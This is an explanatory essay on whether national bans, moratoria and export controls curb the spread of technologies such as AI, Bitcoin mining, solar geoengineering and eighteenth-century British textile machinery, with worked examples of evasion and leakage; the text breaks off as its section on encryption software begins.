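# Whether national bans and moratoria can constrain the spread of AI and other technologies

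## What counts as a ban, as spread and as success

Governments sometimes ban or pause a technology that other countries still allow. In June 2021, China banned Bitcoin mining, in which specialised computers keep the Bitcoin network running and earn new coins in return. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), reported mining in China fell to zero, but some miners moved abroad and others continued in secret, and by late December the network's worldwide computing power had almost returned to its previous level.

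Whether that ban worked depends on what China wanted from it and what would have happened without it. It is similarly uncertain whether restrictions on gene editing, nuclear power and artificial intelligence work, because knowledge, skilled people, money and equipment can move to a permissive country, one that allows what another restricts. The concern in each case is the spread of a technology, which researchers call diffusion and which means growth in its use or production across people, firms and countries.

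### The instruments

A ban is a legal prohibition on researching, making, selling or using a technology, with no end date. A moratorium is a prohibition intended to be temporary, ending on a set date or when some condition is met. In debates about AI development, it is usually called a "pause". Singapore, for example, stopped the growth of its data centres in 2019. Its Ministry of Communications and Information explained in *MCI's response to PQ on advancements in Data Centre efficiency* that the government wanted three years to study how an industry that uses so much electricity and water could grow within the country's climate commitments. The two terms describe how long a prohibition is meant to last, which may differ from how long it does last, because parliaments repeal bans and extend moratoria.

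Under licensing, an activity is illegal without an authority's permission. Singapore moved towards this in January 2022, when its trade minister told Parliament that new data centres could go ahead if they met conditions and that the country would be more selective about projects, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Singapore lifts data center moratorium but sets conditions*. Licensing comes close to a ban when the authority grants very few licences.

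A funding restriction is much weaker. The government refuses to fund an activity but leaves it legal, so a laboratory with private funding can continue. Newspapers often call this a ban too, which overstates it, although the practical difference may be small in a field that depends almost entirely on public grants.

Unlike domestic bans, export controls aim to keep a technology from foreigners. They forbid sending goods, software or knowledge to certain countries or people without a licence, and people at home can normally go on using the technology. But an export control can also act as a domestic moratorium on use, as one did for about two and a half weeks in June 2026. On 12 June the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US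 government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it would comply by switching both models off for all customers, Americans included. A US official confirmed that the letter giving the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) reports that the department dropped the licence requirement on 30 June, after Anthropic promised among other things to report malicious activity to the government.

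### The stage that a restriction targets

A technology passes through research, production, sale and use, and a law that bans one of these can leave the others legal. Norway's ban on AI, reported in Euronews' *Before New York City, Norway had already banned AI in schools* (2026), applies only to use in schools. Such a ban does not stop anyone from developing a model or selling it to an office.

The European Union's AI Act reaches further. Since 2 February 2025, its Article 5 has prohibited practices such as manipulating people with subliminal techniques in ways that risk significant harm. Taylor Wessing's *Prohibited AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the acts covered as placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. The list does not include building one. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch points out that a European company may therefore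 still make a system that is illegal in Europe and export it.

Restrictions can also start much earlier. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) discusses prohibitions on some kinds of algorithmic research, limits on the computing power used to train a model, and a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. Each would leave something unrestricted. A halt to chip production would not affect chips already in data centres, so it would prevent a dangerous system only if the hardware for that system did not yet exist (according to the paper, this may be so). A limit on computing power would leave researchers free to look for algorithms that need less of it.

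### Four meanings of "it worked"

People who disagree about whether a ban worked are often measuring different things. The simplest measure is how much of the banned activity continues in the country. By that measure, China's ban on Bitcoin mining succeeded completely for two months, because the country's reported share of world mining fell to zero in July and August 2021. The share was back at 21% by January 2022 and was 14% at the end of October 2025, with the ban still in force, according to a Reuters report reprinted by GulfBase (2025).

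The Chinese ban looks much less successful when measured by worldwide activity. But the Bitcoin network's computing power did collapse in June 2021 and took about six months to recover. This counts as a delay, because the technology reached a given level later than it would have without the restriction. A delay can be worthwhile even when the final level is the same, for instance if somebody uses the time to make the technology safer.

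A restriction may also change the form of a technology without much changing its quantity. *Building Green Data Centres* (Rajah & Tann Asia, 2022) reports that after Singapore's pause, the government proposed to allow new data centres of 10 to 30 megawatts each, with a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 or less. This is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, so a lower ratio means less energy used for cooling and everything else per unit of computing energy. If the aim was cleaner data centres, counting them would not show whether the restriction worked.

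### What would have happened anyway

All four judgements depend on what would have happened without the restriction (the counterfactual), which nobody observed. Without it, activity at home might have declined anyway, the world total might have grown faster, and Singapore's builders might still have reached a ratio of 1.3.

Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), collected historical cases that show how easy it is to misjudge why a technology didn't spread. Electric cars had an equal share of the American market in the 1900s and soon declined, largely for cultural reasons. If a state had banned them in 1905, anyone comparing the market before and after would have attributed the whole decline to the ban. In England, investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they mistakenly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas is mainly concerned with the opposite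 error, which is to overlook real restraint. Technologies that nobody built end up in footnotes, and when historians do notice one, they tend to assume that it would never have worked. This makes restraint look rarer than it was, although Maas grants that cost or doubts about feasibility did end some projects.

Difference-in-differences is a common way to estimate a counterfactual. It compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. Take two invented countries, A and B, with 100 data centres each. A forbids new ones but lets the old ones run. Two years later some of A's have closed and it has 90, while B has 130. The before-and-after comparison gives a loss of 10. But B grew by 30 in the same period, and if A would have done the same, the ban cost A 40:

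(90 − 100) − (130 − 100) = −40

The "if" in that sentence is the parallel-trends assumption, which *A primer on optimal transport for causal inference with observational data* (2025) presents as the idea on which the whole method rests. Data from after the ban can't confirm it, because we can't observe A without the ban. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) adds the condition that nobody acts on the rule before it starts. Bitcoin mining may well violate that condition. China's share of the world total fell from 43.98% in April 2021 to 34.25% in May, the month before the ban, according to Cambridge data reported in *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (2025). A study that used May as its starting point would miss any part of that fall caused by miners anticipating the ban.

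A worse problem for anyone studying national bans is leakage, the part of the activity lost at home that reappears in other countries because of the ban. Suppose developers had planned 15 of B's new data centres for A and moved them because of the ban. Without the ban, B would have grown only to 115, and so would A.

| | Before | Two years later, with the ban | Two years later, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
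| Country A | 100 | 90 | 115 |
| Country B | 100 | 130 | 115 |
| Both together | 200 | 220 | 230 |

The ban left A with 25 fewer data centres and the two countries together with 10 fewer. The method still gives a loss of 40, because the ban also added 15 data centres to the comparison country. *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) shows that, in general, the estimate equals the direct effect, plus any spillover among the restricted places, minus the spillover onto the comparison places. Here that is −25 + 0 − 15 = −40. So the more activity a ban merely pushes across the border, the more effective it can look in a careless study.

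One remedy is to compare A only with places that the displaced activity does not reach. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) works through a case where the researcher already knows which unrestricted units are exposed. If a product has a world market, every country may be exposed, and the researcher then has to use data from the years before the ban to project what would have happened without it.

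Evasion, meaning prohibited activity that continues inside the banning country, biases the result the other way. When Italy blocked the chatbot ChatGPT in 2023, *Beyond Code* (2025) found an immediate 8.7% fall in the productivity of software developers there, relative to developers elsewhere. Some developers in Italy probably kept using the chatbot through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, so the 8.7% is an average over those who lost access and those who did not. If a quarter of the developers had kept access (an invented figure), the fall among the others would have been about 11.6%.

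### Evasion, leakage and the net effect

Three quantities determine how much a national ban reduces the world total. Let *s* be the share of world activity that the country would have had without the ban, *e* the fraction of that activity that continues illegally at home, and *l* the fraction of the loss at home that reappears abroad. Climate researchers measure leakage in the same way as *l*. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC (2007), defined carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that act, divided by the reduction inside them. The glossary entry for *leakage effect* from IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, makes explicit that the reduction is relative to a baseline, so this measure also requires a counterfactual.

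The home country loses everything that does not continue illegally:

loss at home = *s*(1 − *e*)

A fraction *l* of that loss turns up elsewhere, and the world loses the rest:

net loss to the world = *s*(1 − *e*)(1 − *l*)

Suppose a country with 20% of world activity bans it, with evasion of 25% and leakage of 60%. If world activity starts at 100 points, the country has 20, of which 5 continue illegally and 15 stop. Leakage applies only to the 15 that stop, because the other 5 are still in the country. So 9 points reappear abroad, and the world total falls by 6, to 94. Applying the 60% to all 20 points would wrongly put 12 points abroad and reduce the world loss to 3.

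The country's share drops from 20% to about 5% (5 out of 94), which makes the ban look much more effective than the 6% fall in the world total does. The resulting delay depends on how fast the technology is growing. A 6% reduction in world activity amounts to a delay of about four months if activity grows by 20% a year, and about one month if it doubles every year.

Leakage can also happen through prices, without anyone moving. The IPCC describes how fuel gets cheaper when some countries burn less of it, which leads others to burn more. Bitcoin has an unusually strong version of this effect because the network issues the same number of new coins however many machines compete for them. When one country's miners drop out, everyone else's expected earnings rise, which draws in new machines. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues, 2024) concludes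 that mining should eventually recover in full unless the ban lowers the price of the coin. A full recovery corresponds to an *l* of 1 in the formula and a net effect of zero.

*l* can also exceed 1 if it measures harm and the activity moves somewhere dirtier. Ibañez and colleagues, who work at blockchain research institutes, find that a mining ban in a country with clean electricity can raise the world's carbon emissions. The effect depends on where the miners go. The paper cites an earlier forecast by Sang and colleagues that a Chinese ban would cut emissions by 0.2% if miners spread out in proportion to existing mining, but raise them by 4.4% if miners went wherever energy and shipping made mining most profitable. *l* can in principle be negative if the banning country made something that producers elsewhere need.

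Real values are hard to estimate. For China, *s* was about 44% in April 2021. By January 2022 its share was 21% and the world total was close to its old level, which puts *e* very roughly at a half. The total's quick recovery suggests an *l* close to 1. But American mining capacity had already grown by two thirds between January and June 2021, before miners could have left China in significant numbers. Without the ban, some of the later growth abroad would still have happened, and the world total would probably have passed its old level by January, so the true *l* was lower than it looks.

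The data can also record evasion as leakage. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubts that Chinese mining really stopped in July and August, and thinks that many miners hid their location behind foreign proxy servers until they felt safe. A miner in Sichuan could therefore appear on the Centre's map as a miner in Germany. The map shows 3% of world mining there, although the Centre knows of no meaningful mining in the country.

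The success of some bans depends little on what other countries do. A country may refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong. Abolishing the death penalty does not fail because another state continues to execute people, and Norway's rule for schools does not fail if Danish pupils use more AI. China also gave largely domestic reasons for its ban on cryptocurrency mining: financial stability and saving energy. Judged by those aims, mines that reopened secretly in China count as failures of the ban, but mines that reopened in Kazakhstan or Texas do not.

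AlgorithmWatch objects that the AI Act leaves European companies free to export prohibited systems. It calls this "a dangerous loophole", since the EU has itself judged them incompatible with human rights. The objection concerns what European companies may do, so it would stand even if leakage were zero and no foreign company ever built such a system.

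## The argument that one country's ban is futile

Critics of national bans argue that they are pointless because someone else will build the technology anyway. This objection matters to a government that wants less of the technology in the world, but not to one that refuses on principle to take part. The technology writer Kevin Kelly makes the critics' case in *The Futility of Prohibition*, published in The Technium. He searched the last thousand years for official bans on a specific technology by a nation, culture or religious group, and found about 40. Few lasted long, and he concluded that "Prohibitions are in effect postponements."

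The full argument has four premises:

1. If a technology is valuable, somebody will build it.
2. At least one country that is able to build it will not share the restriction.
3. The knowledge, people, money and equipment needed to build it can cross borders.
4. The restricting country loses ground to the others and eventually gives up its ban.

### "No effect" and "only a delay"

People draw two different conclusions from this. The strong one is that the ban has no effect on the world, which would be true only if everything lost at home reappeared abroad (a leakage of 1) without delay. The premises don't establish this, since they are only that people and equipment *can* move. The weak conclusion is that a ban delays the technology without preventing it.

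Suppose the leading country would finish a technology in 2030 and the runner-up in 2034. If the leader bans it and no researchers or knowledge cross the border, the world gets it four years later. If the leader's researchers emigrate and help the runner-up finish in 2031, the delay shrinks to one year. The delay could also exceed four years, because runners-up often copy the leader, and without a leader to copy, the second country might need until 2036. The ban would cause no delay only if the runner-up also finished in 2030.

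Kelly argues mainly for the weak conclusion, that a ban only delays a technology, and he accepts that some people, such as the Amish, find a delay useful enough. Showing that a ban is futile also requires showing that the delay has no value, which depends on why the government wanted the delay.

A country can keep a ban at home long after everyone else has the technology, so whether it eventually gives up the ban is a separate question. Kelly's evidence that recent bans end sooner is weaker than it looks, because he included only bans that had ended. He plotted how long each ban lasted against the year it began, saw that recent bans were shorter, and attributed this to the faster turnover of technology. But a ban that began 50 years before he drew the chart could appear on it only if it had lasted less than 50 years, while a medieval ban could have lasted for centuries. Recent bans would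 therefore look shorter even if the typical length of a ban had not changed.

Kelly's longest cases are uncertain too. He says Ming China's ban on exploration ships lasted three centuries, but Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, considers the content, length and effect of China's sea bans highly debatable. Kelly says Japan's ban on guns lasted one century, while Matthijs Maas says it lasted two and a half.

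### The technological completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) gives a more careful version of the claim that somebody will build any valuable technology. In *The Future of Humanity*, he conjectures that as long as "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He calls this the technological completion conjecture.

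He uses "possible" to mean consistent with physical laws and material constraints. The conjecture is about capabilities, so it allows particular technologies to go unbuilt if people can do the same thing in another way. For example, a world without airships can still have air travel. The conjecture also leaves open whether anyone uses the capabilities they obtain. It is therefore compatible with a country banning the use of a technology and persuading others to do the same.

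Bostrom finds it plausible because general progress continues even when everyone neglects a particular technology. Either someone finds an indirect route to the capability, or instruments and understanding improve until a tiny effort is enough. This is a serious problem for permanent bans, which would have to hold while the banned technology became easier to make.

Bostrom names two ways in which the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be so difficult that people never reach it, however long they try. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so even though science continues, for example because of a permanent worldwide ban. Citing the conjecture as proof that such bans must fail is therefore circular, because the conjecture is true only if they fail.

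The conjecture also sets no date for a technology's arrival. Bostrom says that funding one line of research instead of another can bring some capabilities sooner, and he thinks the consequences may depend on the order in which technologies arrive. Sandberg's example of a long delay is the programmable mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage envisioned in the 1820s. Engineers had built most of it by 1991, although the workshops of Babbage's time could probably have made the parts. That history is consistent with the conjecture, despite the delay of about 170 years. A delay can matter a great deal if a remedy arrives during it. Sandberg imagines a world in which vaccines came before long sea voyages, which he thinks would have spared the Americas their massive pandemics.

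Matt Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, reaches a similar position from research on innovation. Existing technologies can be combined in an enormous number of ways, inventors explore these haphazardly, and whatever gets an early lead tends to keep it, so policy can greatly influence the timing, order and details of new technologies. But nature has the same regularities everywhere and inventors can discover them by many paths, so he suspects that the major technological paradigms would eventually appear anyway. This long-run view is of very little use for forecasting the next twenty years.

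### Technologies that nobody built

Maas's survey of technological restraint is the broadest evidence against the idea that somebody will always build a technology. By his count it covers about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need much more analysis. His Verfassungsblog essay describes some of them. The physicist Edward Teller planned 10-gigaton bombs, with 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but they were never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on "death dust", a radiological weapon. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 or so nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered, and a Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet.

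The abandoned nuclear programmes show that a country can decide to go without something powerful that its rivals have, and keep to that decision. They don't show that a valuable technology can go unbuilt, because other states built the bomb. OGAS, a proposed national computer network, may even support the futility argument, since Soviet officials turned it down and the internet came from elsewhere. Death dust and the 10-gigaton bomb are better counterexamples because, as far as anyone knows, every state that could have built them declined.

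The usual reply is that people dropped these technologies because they were unworkable or too expensive. No obvious target would have needed a 10-gigaton bomb, and nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as risky. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars largely to petrol cars seeming more masculine and better suited to touring, but it is at least as plausible that electric cars declined because their batteries held far less energy than a tank of petrol.

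Maas answers that people forget unbuilt technologies, or assume too readily that they never had a chance, so his list may be too short. That is reasonable, but people also forget unworkable ideas, so a longer list might contain just as large a share of unworkable ones. Maas finds genuine concern about risk, treaties, international standing or public pressure in only "a few cases".

The survey also can't show how often people abandon promising technologies, because nobody has counted the ones that people could have abandoned but built. Its examples can refute the claim that somebody *always* builds a promising technology, but they aren't enough to estimate the odds that somebody will build the next one.

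### Technologies that were tempting and still resisted

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mainly fall on others. These criteria are meant to exclude technologies that were worthless or unworkable. For example, a company that drops a product because it would lose money doesn't qualify. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, so the cases can't be used to estimate how common restraint is.

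They have investigated three cases, which AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* summarises with very rough estimates of what was at stake:

| Technology | Who held back | Value forgone | AI Impacts' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | Global organisations and large countries | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups oppose the experiments that would have to come first |
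| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions, local protests that became national movements, accidents |
| Vaccine challenge trials | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1,000,000 lives, for COVID-19 | Boards take the blame for harm and get little credit for benefits |

In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. The first one for a COVID-19 vaccine took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

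AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws general lessons from these cases, and several of them count against the futility argument. Social norms can be a strong deterrent, especially when regulators can enforce the rules. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of medical ethics would have risked its professional standing and perhaps its existence, which matter more than a fine. Norms differ between countries, as with nuclear plants, which France builds and Italy doesn't. But scientists belong to international communities, so a taboo among them can spread a restriction to many countries that have signed no agreement.

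Preventing use also slows development. Many technologies have a learning curve, meaning that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total past output doubles. Suppose the cost falls by 20% with each doubling, and a country that would have made half of all units so far had instead banned production, with none of it moving elsewhere. Past output would be half what it would have been, and each unit would cost 25% more everywhere, including in countries without a ban. AI Impacts thinks something like this happened to nuclear power.

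Regulators' incentives also help explain why restrictions last. Officials get blamed for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something useful. So losing money may not be enough to make a country lift a restriction.

AI Impacts has a large doubt about its own cases, because the people who could have built the technologies might not have captured their value. Releasing vaccines two months earlier would have saved many lives, but it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned more from them. The financial incentive might therefore have been closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion. If so, these cases don't rule out a narrower version of the premise, that somebody will build a technology if those able to build it would also profit from it. AI Impacts expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. If that's right, its examples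 overstate how likely restraint over AI is.

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering is the hardest of these cases to interpret. In its most discussed form, stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft would spray reflective particles high into the atmosphere. The idea comes from volcanoes. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* describes how the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo filled the stratosphere with aerosols and slightly cooled the planet. A planet-wide programme could start to lower average temperatures within months, according to Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026).

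It would also be cheap. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates direct costs of $1–10 billion a year and worldwide benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, so the benefits would be 100 to 10,000 times the direct costs. Indirect costs, such as lost solar power, could add up to about $100 billion a year, but even then the benefits would be 9 to 99 times the total costs. But a single large country that went ahead would gain only about $10 billion a year compared with its existing climate policies, which is a hundredth to a thousandth of the benefit to the world.

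Few countries could cool the planet by injecting aerosols into the stratosphere. In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) consider a programme that lowers global temperature by 1°C by mid-century. It would need a hundred or more specialised aircraft, which limits it to ten states, and only the United States and China could continue alone against strong opposition. *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026), a research summary from Harvard's Salata Institute, likewise describes rogue players as unlikely to take control.

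No country has deployed solar geoengineering. AI Impacts attributes this to a chain of opposition that starts with research. Until 2006 there was a taboo on publishing about the subject, and only one or two papers appeared each year. Many scientists feared that the idea would weaken efforts to cut emissions. The climate scientist Jessica Wan describes this worry in *'It's extremely controversial'* (O'Callaghan, 2026). The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen then broke the taboo, and by 2009 more than 50 papers appeared a year. Outdoor experiments remained very difficult. Researchers attempted two between 2010 and 2023, and neither took place. Most climate scientists were opposed, public funders rarely paid, and small environmental groups campaigned against each proposal.

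The alternative explanation is that the technology isn't ready. Harvard Magazine's *Emergency Response to Climate Tipping Points* (2024) quotes Wake Smith, who co-wrote the deployment study, as saying that there had been no relevant field experiments in the stratosphere and that the technology was "very immature". Lazard's collection explains that climate models disagree about rainfall, in some regions even about whether it would increase or decrease. A government that cooled the world could damage its own monsoon. The cost estimates may also be too low. The Debrief reports a theoretical price of about $10 billion a year per degree of cooling, but it also reports a study led by Columbia University which found that success depends as much on governance as on physics, because several countries might start spraying without coordinating.

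Governments have also lost little by waiting so far, since the particles would work within months and the decision can be left until warming gets worse. This makes the lack of deployment unsurprising, as AI Impacts concedes, but it doesn't explain why there has been so little research. Opponents reject experiments because nobody has shown that the method is safe, but showing that would require experiments.

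The main reason no government has used solar geoengineering is probably that the technology is immature, largely because people have held back from researching it. This is good evidence that people can delay a cheap and potentially valuable technology for decades without a treaty, but poor evidence that they can prevent one, because this form of restraint weakens as soon as somebody does the research.

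### Geoengineering in 2026

Governments have begun to write the taboo on solar geoengineering into law. Mexico's environment ministry announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit experiments, after an American start-up had released balloons there. Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida have banned both research and deployment, according to *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research*, a Federation of American Scientists paper that opposes such bans. The paper counts 70 ban bills in 29 states during the latest legislative session, only one of which passed. The federation's *Climate Permitting Works*, from November 2026, praises Alaska for turning away from a ban towards close oversight.

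The state bans don't yet provide much evidence about whether a ban is futile. The Federation points out that nobody was doing geoengineering in Florida when the state banned it, and attributes such laws largely to misinformation, including the theory that aircraft trails are secret chemical spraying. The law also doesn't protect Florida from geoengineering, because particles released elsewhere would spread and dim the sunlight there too. Only an agreement among the few countries capable of geoengineering could protect it. A campaign is seeking an international Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, but Lazard's collection notes that the UN Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions on the subject and adopted neither.

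Meanwhile, more people have found reasons to develop solar geoengineering. *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting* (Hiar, 2026) reports that investors in Stardust, a start-up that raised $60 million in 2025, are betting that governments will one day pay for its technology. If they are right, a private company will capture some of the value, which would partly resolve AI Impacts' doubt about who could. In the same article, two former government insiders describe American and European policymakers who are considering the technology but won't yet say so in public, and some mainstream environmental groups now openly ask for more research. In *Trump ally floats Republican pitch for sun-blocking technologies* (Hiar, 2026), a former adviser to Donald Trump gives a different reason to support research, which is that it might give fossil fuels a temporary lifeline.

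The field now has public funding too. In May 2025, ARIA, a British government research agency, announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including some small outdoor experiments. It also funds work on governance, including part of the research time for Möller and Young's *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering*. In November 2026, researchers, advocates and funders attended a private meeting in Iceland, which Heatmap News described in *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). The world still hasn't decided whether to use the technology, as Kushnir noted on 3 December in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (2026).

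### What remains to be decided

Whether every country refrains from geoengineering depends heavily on how many are capable of it. Suppose that each capable country independently has a 5% chance of going ahead in a given decade (an invented figure). With ten such countries, the chance that all of them hold back is about 60%. With a hundred, it is under 1%. Real governments influence one another, so a shared taboo makes it more likely that they all hold back, while rivalry makes it less likely. Whether other countries will share a restriction therefore depends on the technology, and can change as the technology gets cheaper and more countries can afford it.

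Knowledge, people and equipment can cross borders to some degree in almost every field, so whether a ban is futile depends on how much moves abroad because of it and how long that takes to become useful there. If most of a laboratory's work depends on one team and a few machines, a permissive country may replace it within a year or two. But the ban may cause a long delay, even with every border open, if the work depends on suppliers and experience that took decades to build up.

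The remaining prediction is that the restricting country will fall behind and lift its restrictions. Stem-cell research, genetically modified crops and nuclear power test this better than geoengineering does, because some countries went ahead with each of them while others held back. If countries kept their restrictions for decades after the disadvantages became obvious, the futility argument is wrong about how restricting countries behave, even where it is right that a ban won't stop the technology worldwide.

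## How information, people and equipment cross borders

How much of a banned activity reappears abroad, and how soon, depends on what has to cross the border. Building the technology in another country may require its design, people who can make it work, machines, and money, which move at very different speeds.

Export controls such as Britain's old laws on textile workers and the American restrictions on encryption show how readily people and information cross borders even when a government tries to keep them in. Domestic bans, such as China's ban on Bitcoin mining, are more common and usually let specialists leave, so those specialists should find it easier to go than an eighteenth-century cotton spinner did.

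### People: Britain's textile workers

In the eighteenth century Britain led the world in textile machinery and wanted to keep its lead. *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy, 1973) counts ten major laws that Parliament passed between 1695 and 1799 against the emigration of artisans and the export of machines. The best known, an Act of 1719 (dated 1718 in the official table of statutes), made it a crime to recruit British artisans for work abroad.

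The government printed summaries of the penalties in its official newspaper, The Gazette. Under the 1719 Act, a recruiter faced a fine of up to £100 and three months in prison. An artisan working abroad who ignored an official warning to come home within six months lost his land and goods in Britain and his right to inherit, and legally became an alien. In 1749 Parliament raised the recruiter's penalty to £500 and a year in prison for each worker, and set a £200 fine for exporting tools used to make wool or silk. By 1786, according to another Gazette notice, the export ban also covered machines for the cotton, iron and steel industries, along with models and plans of them, so the law tried to block information as well as people and equipment.

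Britain restricted machinery exports to stop foreigners from using British machines to compete with British manufacturers. Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical calculators, objected in an 1832 chapter called *On the Exportation of Machinery* that this sacrificed the interests of the people who made the machines.

Artisans kept leaving Britain despite official warnings. The Gazette printed its warning in March 1785 and was still printing it in December 1814, each time admitting that several artisans had gone abroad "from Time to Time". Port officers couldn't see a skill, so they had to rely on what passengers told them. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) cites a letter by Samuel Mearbeck, who reached Boston with his cutlery tools. American customs officers asked him how he had got out of England without swearing a false oath. Joseph Hague got out even though the British government's register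 of emigrants recorded him sailing from Liverpool in May 1774. By the following year he had built the first known spinning jenny in Philadelphia. The jenny was a hand-powered machine that spun many threads at once.

Foreign employers and governments also offered British workers a great deal to move abroad. John Harris, a historian of industrial espionage, found that France kept acquiring key British workers and machinery despite the 1719 Act. One recruiter, John Holker, a Catholic exile from near Manchester, worked for the French government for several decades, according to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*. Witnesses told Parliament in 1824 that French manufacturers or their agents visited English workshops, probably at meal or closing times, and offered high wages. Contracts, debts and a passport system then kept the workers in France, though some employers sent them back to England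 for the latest machines and more recruits.

In 1788, Pennsylvania awarded £100 to a mechanic called John Hague. Samuel Slater read about the award in a newspaper in Derbyshire and decided to leave for the United States, where he set up the country's first successful water-powered cotton mill. Nobody had recruited him, so the heavy penalties for recruiters did not stop him from leaving.

### Why drawings were not enough

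Employers wanted workers because much of the skill was tacit, learned by practice and impossible to write down fully. In 1783 a spinning mule, a new machine for making fine yarn, arrived in Philadelphia from England. Joseph Hague, who had built the jenny, tried and failed to assemble it. Jeremy uses the episode to show that a country trying a new technology for the first time needs both the hardware and a mechanic who understands it.

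In 1824 and 1825, British engineers and manufacturers disagreed in evidence to parliamentary committees about what foreigners needed in order to copy the new textile machines. London engineers led by Henry Maudslay thought that drawings from an encyclopaedia would be enough. Manufacturers from Manchester, Glasgow and Norfolk said that even a model was not enough and that a copyist needed a full-size machine. William Fairbairn, a Manchester millwright, said that the French had obtained English machines but "have failed in setting them to work".

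Jeremy suspects that each side was generalising from its own workshops. Maudslay had developed precision metal-cutting tools, which made it easier to produce an accurate part from a drawing, but his London colleagues had built hardly any textile machinery. Machine-makers around Manchester still did more by hand. If he is right, both sides may have been correct about their own methods, and the need for tacit skill was falling as precision tools spread. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about Jeremy's later article, adds that British policy was slow to adjust as machines and blueprints became more important than individual artisans.

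The first transfer is also harder than later ones. Once a country has people who can run a technology, they can learn about improvements from drawings, books or sample machines. A law against emigration is therefore most useful before the first few experts leave.

### How much the British laws slowed the technology

Jeremy's notes give dates for several machines, and these allow a rough measure of how long textile technology took to reach the Philadelphia region:

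| Technology | Patented in Britain | Present around Philadelphia | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning jenny | 1770 | By 1775 | 5 years or less |
| Water frame (Richard Arkwright's machine, which spun thread with rollers) | 1769 | By 1790 | About 21 years |
| Device that stops a power loom when the shuttle jams | 1796 | By 1814 | About 18 years |

The laws delayed a machine by at most the whole gap, and probably by much less. New machines took time to spread within Britain too, and Jeremy attributes the timing in Philadelphia to market forces and technical constraints as well as to official efforts to encourage or discourage the transfer. To isolate the effect of the laws, we would need a comparison, such as a similar machine that Britain allowed people to export.

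A machine can also arrive long before it is widely used. The first mule arrived 37 years before the region's 1820 census of manufactures, but only 820 of the 5,728 spindles that Jeremy could match to a type of machine in that census were on mules. The laws may have limited the use of mules by keeping experienced mule spinners scarce, but local demand for coarse cloth would also have limited it.

Parliament repealed much of the legislation in 1824 and 1825 but kept controls on exporting machinery until 1843. Between those changes, an engineer could legally emigrate and build a machine abroad that he wasn't allowed to ship there. Jeremy concludes that the policy became more and more contradictory and impossible to enforce, despite the ingenuity of the officials in charge. According to the blog post on his article, smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against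 discovery. Many industrialists had also turned against the controls. Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* gives two of their reasons: the controls shrank the market for British machines, and they encouraged other countries to develop their own.

Few emigrants were needed to transfer an industry. In *Artisans Abroad*, Bensimon (2023) estimates that thousands of British workers moved to continental Europe between 1815 and 1870, and argues that they contributed significantly to its industrial take-off. He calls the flow "small-scale, but high value" (quoted in Neudorf's 2024 review of the book). A government that stops nine out of ten emigrants may therefore still fail to keep the technology from spreading, if the tenth can train others.

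### Information: American encryption software

Designs are easy to copy, and nobody can recall a copy once it is abroad. They spread more slowly when the recipient needs additional skill or equipment to use them. A drawing of a water frame was of little use to someone who couldn't cut accurate rollers. But anyone with a suitable computer can run a copied program, so software is among the hardest technologies to contain.

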